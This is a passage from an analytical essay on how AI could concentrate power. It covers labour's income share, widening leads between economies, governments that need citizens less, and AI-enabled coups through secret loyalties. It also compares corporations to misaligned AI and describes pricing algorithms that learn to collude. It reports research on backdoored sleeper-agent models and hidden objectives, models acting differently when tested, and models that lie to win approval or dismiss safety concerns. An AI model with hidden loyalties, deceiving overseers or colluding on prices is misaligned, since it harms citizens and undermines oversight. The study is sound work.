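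The argument that AI could change this has four steps: income moves from workers to the owners of AI, one developer or country pulls ahead, governments come to depend less on their citizens, and a small group takes over public institutions or makes them irrelevant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such an argument doesn't automatically support the others. The steps could also happen in a different order, or some could be skipped. A coup could happen before mass unemployment, and governments could come to depend less on their citizens even if many AI companies were competing.

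### Income moves from workers to owners

American workers received 52.8 per cent of the country's income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. For more than half a century after the Second World War, they had received between 60 and 65 per cent. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cited these figures at Yale University in November, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). The decline began in 2001, so AI can't explain most of it. It was especially steep over the past year, but Barr said some of that recent drop reflects measurement problems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

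Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Governor Barr described two possible outcomes, without forecasting either. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity, and small businesses would gain skills and information that they can't afford today. If a handful of companies win, profits will go to their owners and labour's share of income will keep falling. So far the evidence looks more like the competitive scenario. According to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, Barr said that few workers had lost their jobs to AI and that competition had kept access to it fairly broad.

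Nobody knows when AI might replace most workers. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. They gave the same odds that it would be able to automate every occupation by 2116, although the two questions sound much the same.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income tripled while labour's share halved from 60 to 30 per cent, workers as a group would earn 50 per cent more. The economist William Nordhaus has described a future in which capital receives nearly all income, but the small amount going to labour keeps growing. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, ask whether workers would benefit from that amount if the things AI produces stayed expensive.

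Their main model divides an economy into two sectors. In one, many firms make slightly different products with skilled and unskilled workers, until a foreign monopolist offers the firms AI that replaces all the unskilled workers. Everyone who loses a job moves to the other sector, which can't use AI. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so pay for unskilled work falls.

Suppose the displaced workers used to earn 100 and spend half their money on each sector's products. Both products cost 1 at first, and the price in the sector without AI stays there. In the model, the cost of living is then the square root of the price in the AI sector. Cheap AI cuts that price to 0.64, so the cost of living falls to 0.8. But the workers' pay falls to 70, which leaves them with real pay of

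70 / √0.64 = 87.5

If the monopolist then raises its fee until the AI sector's price reaches 0.85, their real pay becomes

70 / √0.85 ≈ 76

Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". When a machine becomes more expensive, the workers it replaced normally benefit because some employers hire them back. In this model, firms either adopt the AI or they don't, so a small increase in the fee raises product prices without bringing back any jobs.

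The workers' low pay stops the monopolist from charging still more. If unskilled pay was half of the firms' costs and skilled pay hasn't changed, a 30 per cent cut in unskilled pay makes the old way of working 15 per cent cheaper. Firms would go back to it if using AI cost more than this reduced amount, so the monopolist typically charges up to that limit.

It can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access. The number of firms the AI sector can support is proportional to

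total income / (F + φ)

where F is a firm's other fixed cost and φ is the access fee. If the two are equal, the same total income supports only half as many firms as it would with no access fee, and customers have half as many products to choose from. A regulator who capped only the access fee or only the charge for use would push the monopolist to raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both.

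The model assumes that AI is imported and its profits leave the country. This fits most countries better than it fits the United States, where much of the profit stays. But American profits don't spread very far either, because the richest 1 per cent of households own about a third of the country's wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited. The result also depends on how the sector without AI combines skilled and unskilled workers. If it needs them in nearly fixed proportions, a higher fee can even raise unskilled pay, because skilled workers who leave the AI sector need unskilled colleagues.

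Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that an AI company that cared most about a stable labour market should charge more than the most profitable price in the short run, especially if its AI might displace low-paid workers. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council.) This seems to conflict with the case against high prices, but they can both be right. A high price slows displacement while firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI, but after they adopt it, the price mainly costs the firms' customers money.

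Competition and open-weight models can prevent only part of the harm. If they pushed the monopolist's fee back down, the workers in the example would recover from 76 to 87.5 but still be worse off than before AI. Making up the rest would require taxing those who gained or spending public money on work such as teaching and nursing, which could employ displaced workers at better pay. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership could make such taxes harder to pass by giving the owners more political power.

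### How a lead can grow

As with AI models, one economy can stay a fixed time behind another while the gap between them widens. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse show this with a toy model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The size of an economy at time t is

E(t) = e^(t^n)

If n is 1, the economy grows by the same percentage in every period. If n is more than 1, the percentage keeps rising.

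Suppose the leader has reached time t on this path and the follower is 0.5 behind. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

R = e^(t^n − (t − 0.5)^n)

| Type of growth | Leader's advantage at t = 1 | Leader's advantage at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up (n = 2) | 2.1 times | 15.6 times |
| Steady (n = 1) | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| Slowing down (n = 0.5) | 1.34 times | 1.16 times |

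When n is 2, the leader's growth rate is 2t and the follower's is 2t − 1. The leader always grows faster, although both are on the same path and the follower has made no mistakes. A small head start therefore becomes a large advantage even if the leader does nothing to exclude the follower.

The argument depends on growth continuing to accelerate. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived, which is much closer to the middle row of the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to break this pattern, because AI could do research and robots could build more robots. They estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could replace $250,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in less than six months. The first robots might pay for themselves that quickly, but the estimate values their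 work at today's wages. If robots became plentiful, the price of such work would fall, and so would the return on building another robot.

80,000 Hours asks whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company that earns 1 per cent of the world's income doubled in size every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would earn half of the world's income after about seven years and 99 per cent after about fourteen. But a company that sells to the rest of the world can't earn more than its customers can spend. To approach 99 per cent, it would have to own mines, factories and power stations and produce mostly for itself. Governments would have years to notice this growth and could tax the company, refuse it permits or seize its property.

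Followers can also catch up, for instance by downloading open-weight models. But if growth kept speeding up, a constant delay would leave followers further and further behind. To keep the leader's advantage at 2.1 times when t is 3, they would have to cut their delay from 0.5 to about 0.13, which means open models would need to arrive almost four times as quickly after the models they match.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

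Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees doubt these models can be released safely, and some are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the company permanently.

Renting out a model may be at least as profitable as keeping it private. Suppose a job that now costs any company 100 would cost 20 with the model, before any fee to the developer. The developer could charge just under 80 a job and collect nearly the whole saving across an industry without running any of the businesses. This is the Chicago school's single-profit argument again, and it suggests that a developer who keeps its best model private has some other reason.

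A company may keep a model private for safety, or because it fears that customers would copy it. But some uses of a model are valuable only while nobody else has it. A model that predicts share prices loses its value once every trader can use it. A model that finds security flaws gives its owner far more power if the people who run the software can't find the flaws first. The owner could also use a private model to plan political campaigns or speed up its own research. Market shares would not reflect any of these uses, because they measure only what companies sell.

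Safety and the spread of power can conflict. Releasing a model that can help design biological weapons gives criminals that ability, but withholding it leaves the ability with a few executives and researchers. 80,000 Hours proposes that developers share their best models widely when that is safe and otherwise give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Several bodies would be harder to mislead or pressure than one, but someone could steal the model from any of them, so broader access requires better security.

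### Governments that need their citizens less

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need employees and customers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them. No single step would look like a disaster. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind neighbouring countries if they held back.

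This argument applies even if no firm dominates, so competition among AI companies doesn't solve the problem. By lowering prices, competition might lead AI to replace workers faster than it would under a monopoly.

If workers' share of income falls, a government could come to depend more on the owners of capital for revenue. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 10 per cent. Wages provide 18 of its 22 in revenue. If workers' share then falls to 20 and the wage tax is unchanged, the government has to double the tax on capital to 20 per cent to collect the same 22, and 16 of that now comes from owners. This gives it a stronger reason to keep the owners happy, and if there are only a few of them, each can threaten to leave.

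Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil. A ruler with oil money can pay for an army and a palace without educated workers or willing taxpayers. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no general sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it now taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saves much of the money in a public fund. A government could tax and save AI profits in the same way, although an AI company, unlike an oil field, may be able to move abroad.

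The historical evidence is mixed on how much citizens' rights depend on their usefulness. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, but New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without such a war. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions because retirees vote. This is good evidence that votes can protect people with little economic power. But workers who expect to retire one day also have a reason to defend pensions, and nobody has seen what happens to elections when most of the population has no work to withhold.

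80,000 Hours adds that elections held every few years might be too slow if AI changed the economy within months, and that misinformation and lobbying could distort them. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to take back the decisions they have handed to AI. No democracy is near that point today, but a government that couldn't run its tax office or its army without one company's AI would be closer to it, even if it still held elections.

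### Taking over institutions

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow but failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

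They describe three main dangers. A head of government could deploy military and administrative AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which later versions might inherit because AI helps to build them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. 80,000 Hours notes that a small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

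A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If each plotter has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, a plot of 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 95 per cent chance. Copies of one AI model, however, are likely to behave alike. If the model cooperates with the plot, a million copies probably will too, but if its training has made it reliably refuse, the plotters lose their whole workforce. How developers train military and government AI therefore matters far more than the character of any individual soldier.

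Experiments give some support to the idea that AI models could have secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when it was told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. Hidden aims can survive training, but outsiders have a fair chance of finding them if the developer gives them that access. Neither experiment tested anything as complicated as loyalty to a person over many years.

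A company that attempted a coup would also face a state with police, courts and an army. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This is strong evidence that the government has more power than a leading AI developer today, but weaker evidence about a future in which the army relies on a developer's models and can't easily replace them.

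The government's strength is also a danger. A president who can make a company withdraw its models might be able to make it hand them over, and the most likely leader of an AI-enabled coup may be someone who already holds office. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. It would help to have courts and legislatures that can check both groups, and several suppliers of military AI, so that no single company or hidden loyalty in its AI could compromise the whole force.

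A small group might not need force to hold power if it could control what others know. People increasingly rely on AI to explain the news and advise them on decisions, and these systems could favour their makers in ways that are hard to spot. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored e-books, most shoppers did not notice that a chatbot was steering them. Choosing a book matters much less than voting, and people can compare what several chatbots and newspapers tell them. But voters, journalists and regulators can resist a concentration of power only if they find out about it in time.

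No one can calculate the chance of an event like this from past cases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe, and gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance. Their answers are more useful for comparing risks than as probabilities.

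### Why such power might last

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings far fewer. A ruler who could replace ministers, generals and secret police with obedient AI would have much less to fear from insiders, and strikes would achieve little in an economy that ran without workers. The regime could also survive the ruler's death. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and go on replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

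Permanent rule through AI would be hard to achieve because it requires nearly complete automation, reliable control of AI and the absence of strong rivals, all at the same time. A model that never changed would become outdated, but each update could shift its loyalties or give someone a chance to tamper with them. If several people shared power, they could still quarrel over who gave the orders. Foreign countries with their own AI could also put pressure on the regime, unless it had already become more powerful than they were.

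People who could lose power in such a world have more power now than they would have then. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that agreements to share power, and steps such as spreading data centres across several democracies, must come before AI takes over most research. Acting early also has risks. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising how a small group could seize control might give someone the idea or start a race to do it first. It prefers measures that would be of little use to someone planning a takeover, such as transparency rules and audits for hidden loyalties.

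## The corporation as a comparison for misaligned AI

An AI system can be dangerous because it obeys a would-be dictator, or because it is misaligned and pursues something other than what its owner wants. Several writers think people have lived with something like misaligned AI for centuries, because corporations pursue profit at other people's expense, but they draw very different conclusions from the resemblance.

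### Slow AI and runaway capitalism

In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He started from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. A company has an overt goal, such as making cars, and an implicit one, revenue, because without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company buys it. It usually earns revenue by making cars, but it can also change its surroundings so that money comes in regardless. In Stross's account, carmakers lobbied for laws that suited cars. Cities then spread out, which was bad for buses and trams because they work best where people live close together.

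Regulators are supposed to prevent this, but industries sometimes capture them, and regulators often act too late. Stross said the EU's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them, would have been useful in the mid-1990s. It arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. Stross expected regulators to do even worse with software, which changes faster than companies do.

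In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay from the same month, Ted Chiang used the comparison to argue against worrying about AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang said that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and consider whether its actions are a good idea. He said corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using their own insight. He concluded that technology executives who pursue growth above all else imagine a superintelligent AI doing the same, and that the real danger was the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

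In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang and agreed that corporations and future AIs resemble each other. He gave the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but which has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he argued that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and that is no reason to think nobody will ever build one. Alexander also pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the worry about AI before technology billionaires took it up. Alexander is right about the logic. If corporations do harm because they pursue one goal and ignore everything else, that is a reason to expect harm from AI that does the same. Chiang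 may still be right that dominant companies are the more urgent problem, but showing that would require comparing the two risks, which Chiang's essay doesn't do.

In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extended the comparison to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. They called these "shoggoths", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that AI researchers had adopted as a joke about language models. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell explains that each condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold. In a market, for example, a battery maker needs to know what lithium costs, but not how it is mined. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of text. Shalizi adds corporations to the list in *On Shoggothim* (2023), on the blog Three-Toed Sloth.

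In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi conclude that fears of an AI revolt distract from studying how language models will change these older systems. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This view fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an AI agent that works towards a goal for hours. Such an agent doesn't need motives of its own to cause trouble. Corporations have no motives either, and Stross's argument doesn't depend on their having any.

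### Managers, AI agents and incomplete contracts

Economists make the comparison in terms of principals and agents. When one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, the agent may do something the principal wouldn't have chosen. Suppose a company's owners promise its manager a bonus for raising earnings per share to $2.20. The company earns $100 million a year and has 50 million shares, so it earns $2 a share. It also has $100 million in cash, which could buy equipment worth $130 million to the owners in the long run. The manager instead spends the cash buying back 5 million of the company's shares at $20 each. The same profit divided among 45 million shares is about $2.22 a share, so the manager gets the bonus, but the owners miss a gain of $30 million.

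An AI agent with the same target could do the same thing even without a bonus to motivate it, because nobody told it that the equipment mattered. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) also uses share buybacks to illustrate how AI can follow its objective "to the letter" but miss what people meant.

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains. If an auditor who charges $5 million would stop the buyback half the time, and the manager spends nothing on reassurance, the cost in millions is

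5 + 0 + 15 = 20

on average, which is better than losing 30. A perfect auditor would leave no loss but might charge more than $20 million, so it can make sense to accept some misbehaviour.

If the owners forbade buybacks, the manager could instead skip $10 million of maintenance, which would lift profit to $110 million and earnings to exactly $2.20 a share. If they forbade that too, the manager could look for something else. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they don't specify what to do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the same is true of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour. Human contracts still work because laws, customs and ordinary decency fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that nobody mentioned, while a robot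 rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that fills the gaps as people do.

Today's language models encode the knowledge that people don't want broken vases. It is harder to get them to act on such knowledge when their training rewards something else.

The gaps can also become more costly as an agent becomes more capable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* examines a simplified world with limited resources, and proves when endless pursuit of an incomplete objective will make people worse off without limit. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 10 between sales, a, and safety, s. The owner's benefit is

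ln(a) + ln(s)

but the agent's objective counts only sales.

| Sales | Safety | Owner's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A weak agent that raises sales only from 2 to 5 makes the owner better off, so the objective looks sound. A stronger agent keeps raising sales, and the owner's benefit falls without limit as safety approaches zero. The loss is unlimited because the formula makes safety indispensable, and it would have a limit if the owner could manage without any safety.

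In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies both this economic theory and the law of agency to AI. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission and whether it can delegate the work. The law has long dealt with such questions about human agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on agents that act extremely fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

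Contracts leave some decisions open, and someone must have the right to make them. Economists call this a residual control right. At OpenAI, a non-profit board had that right. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, then reversed the decision within days because he might have taken key staff to Microsoft. The power to switch off an AI system is a similar right, and it is of little use if the person who holds it can't accept the consequences of using it.

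Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew lessons from the OpenAI dispute for companies and for AI safety. According to Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, Tallarita concluded that corporate governance can't handle catastrophic risks from AI and that governments will have to. A chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit, even though both limited shareholders' influence, because others with large stakes in their future earnings will put pressure on them.

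*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes governing AI the way people have governed self-interested people for thousands of years, by setting rules, watching what happens and making corrections. The goal is a system that people can keep correcting, even if alignment is never perfect.

### What a large company can't do

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety, argues that corporations are not superintelligent, as some people call them, because they are superhuman only at tasks that divide well among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry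 Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet.

The introductory site AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. But they can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers they hire, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

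Arbital adds that corporations often have worse strategies than their cleverest employees and don't pursue their goals consistently. For example, an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the corporation as a superorganism, like an ant colony, that can serve interests its members don't share. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can do things that none of its staff want and still do them badly.

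This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a large company, but a weaker one to Stross, who argued that governments already struggle to control organisations that have no superhuman intelligence.

### How far the resemblance goes

Like the soldiers a coup depends on, a company's employees can refuse to carry out a plan. They can also report it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees had exposed 17 per cent of the large American corporate frauds in their sample, more than auditors or the securities regulator had. This protection weakens when AI takes over the work. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged safety concerns at an imaginary company. When their instructions gave priority to profit, the models dismissed more concerns, even if the instructions also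 warned about the consequences of missing a risk. This happened only in borderline cases, but a worried employee can make the most difference in those cases, because obvious dangers are easier for others to notice. Each trial used a single document, so the experiment can't show how AI would behave over months inside a real company.

Speed is a larger difference between corporations and AI. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls corporations and bureaucracies "slow-AI" and considers the new systems' faster pace the main change. An AI agent can take thousands of actions before its supervisor reads about the first. But agents still have to wait for any deliveries, permits or bank approvals they need, and other AI systems can monitor them at the same speed.

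AI is also much easier to copy than a corporation. A company that opens a hundred branches has to hire and train people, who will disagree with one another and sometimes leave. Copies of an AI system start out identical and could cooperate far more closely. But copying also helps the people trying to control AI. They can test a model in ten thousand staged situations before anyone uses it, which nobody can do with a chief executive. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

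Farrell notes that people can, in principle, follow the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons for it. Tracing a language model's decision back through its training is far harder. But an operator can log everything an AI agent does, while a company's managers can avoid leaving records by meeting in person. An investigator might therefore find out more about what an AI agent did than about what a company did, but less about why the agent did it.

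Courts once had trouble convicting companies of crimes that require intent, because a company has no mind. According to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), they solved this with strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, and the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds together what different employees knew. The paper recommends a similar approach to AI, which would judge systems by their performance and keep humans responsible. This account simplifies the history, since the leading American case on collective knowledge dates only from 1987 and remains controversial. But the history shows that courts can punish an organisation without finding that it has a mind. A fine deters a company because the company has money to lose and managers who care about losing it. An AI agent has no money of its own, so for now the law can only penalise the people and companies behind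 it.

Companies also have limited lifespans. Stross said that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, largely because companies buy one another. Owners can dismiss managers, and courts can dissolve a company. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers much faster, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

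A reader's comment under Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* points out that markets and bureaucracies would disappear if humanity did, but the AI that people fear would not. This difference matters most for fears of extinction. Today's AI would also stop without people, because they run the power stations and chip factories it needs. People therefore have some control over AI, which they would lose if machines ran the whole supply chain.

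### Which conclusions follow

Philosophers of science have a way of judging arguments from analogy that owes much to Mary Hesse's work in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the features two things share, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of the features nobody has yet been able to compare. The hypothetical analogy is the further similarity that someone wants to infer. The inference is strong if the shared features would bring about that similarity and no known difference would prevent it.

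LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, make an inference that passes this test. They argue that companies and learning machines both maximise something under explicit rules, and so tend to end up at the edge of what the rules allow. Suppose a factory profits from every tonne it makes, each tonne releases 2 kilograms of a pollutant, and the legal limit is 100 kilograms. The factory will make 50 tonnes and reach the limit. If the safe amount is really 80 kilograms, it will release 20 too many without breaking the law. But a factory that runs out of customers after 40 tonnes would stop short of the limit, so this doesn't always happen. The argument depends only on a goal to maximise and imperfect rules, which companies and AI systems can share. Greater speed would only help an AI reach the edge sooner.

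LaCroix and Bengio also apply a lesson from AI to companies. Neural networks that learn from examples have done better than programs built from handwritten rules, so they suggest that broad legal principles, interpreted by people, might govern companies better than detailed rules. This argument is less convincing, because judges don't have the millions of examples and quick feedback that a network can learn from. Learned standards are also open to abuse. For example, models that Williams and colleagues trained to win users' approval learned to lie about bookings.

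The claim that existing institutions can govern AI depends on penalties deterring wrongdoing, insiders reporting it, and there being enough time to respond. Companies and AI differ in all three respects. The claim is reasonable for today's AI agents when an identifiable company runs them and can stop them. It is much weaker for agents that act too fast for anyone to supervise, or whose copies their developer cannot control.

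Those differences support Stross's pessimism. If governments struggle to control slow organisations full of people, they will probably find it harder to control fast ones without people. But developers can test and retrain AI in ways that nobody can test or retrain a company, and governments have controlled companies better than Stross's argument implies. Stross credits regulation with making cars much safer. American road deaths per mile have fallen by about three-quarters since Congress began regulating vehicle safety in 1966, although better roads and medical care also helped.

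### A corporate form for AI agents

Nobody has tried penalising AI agents on a large scale, so whether penalties could deter them directly is part of the neutral analogy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way to make such deterrence possible, starting with the difficulty of deciding which AI to penalise. In its example, a home assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

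Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a secure digital certificate that the authorities could trace to the human owners. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to act for the A-corp. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, requires directors to be human, so A-corps would require new law.

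Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal and would get them through an A-corp. The AI in charge would therefore avoid lawsuits and share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. Those that survived would behave like single agents with something to lose, whether or not the AIs were conscious or cared about the law.

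An A-corp can lose only what it owns. Suppose one with $1 million could earn $200,000 from an action that has a 10 per cent chance of doing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but the A-corp's expected loss is only about $100,000, so it goes ahead. Arbel and colleagues would hold the owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but such cases may be rare if the owners don't understand what the AIs are doing. Compulsory insurance would help, because a $5 million premium would make the action unprofitable, but insurers would need to be able to estimate the risk.

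Competition would also favour A-corps that broke the law without getting caught, much as the training method in Krueger and colleagues' experiment favoured learners that changed their environment. Arbel and colleagues also discuss the objections that an AI might obey the law only until it was strong enough to ignore it, and that A-corps could gradually take power from people. If people owned the A-corps, they would receive the profits, but they would have the same problem as the owners in the buyback example, and their manager's decisions would be much harder to follow.

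## AI agents as holders of market power

An A-corp that sold anything would have to set prices, and many ordinary companies already use software to do this. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon products did. If competing pricing programs learned to collude, meaning to coordinate to keep prices up, they could give their owners market power that nobody planned. Economists call collusion tacit when the sellers never communicate.

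### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market with slightly different products. Both used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the round before. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so it kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation, of the profit it would make now and later. After each round it updated the estimate it had just used:

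new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

where α is the speed of learning. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they settled on the prices with the highest estimates. They knew nothing about demand, had no instructions to cooperate, and couldn't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit index:

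Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose there are 100 potential customers and each unit costs 1. In their demand model, each seller earns 22.29 a round if both charge the competitive price of about 1.47, and 33.75 if both charge the monopoly price of about 1.92. If both charge 1.78, each earns 32.30, so

Δ = (32.30 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.87

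The average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether high prices meant that the programs had learned to collude or had just failed to learn. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. If a seller cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58, its profit rises from 32.30 to 35.46. In the next round the other program lowers its price to about 1.55, the first does much the same, and each earns only about 25.40. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds. This punishment made price cuts unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish price cuts, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. This is good evidence that the two programs had learned to collude, at least in this market.

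The pricing programs learned slowly, however. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and companies could train their programs in simulations first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level.

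### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training, because they already have a good deal of knowledge about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 competed in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy received its own cost, its own recent sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. Neither was told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer.

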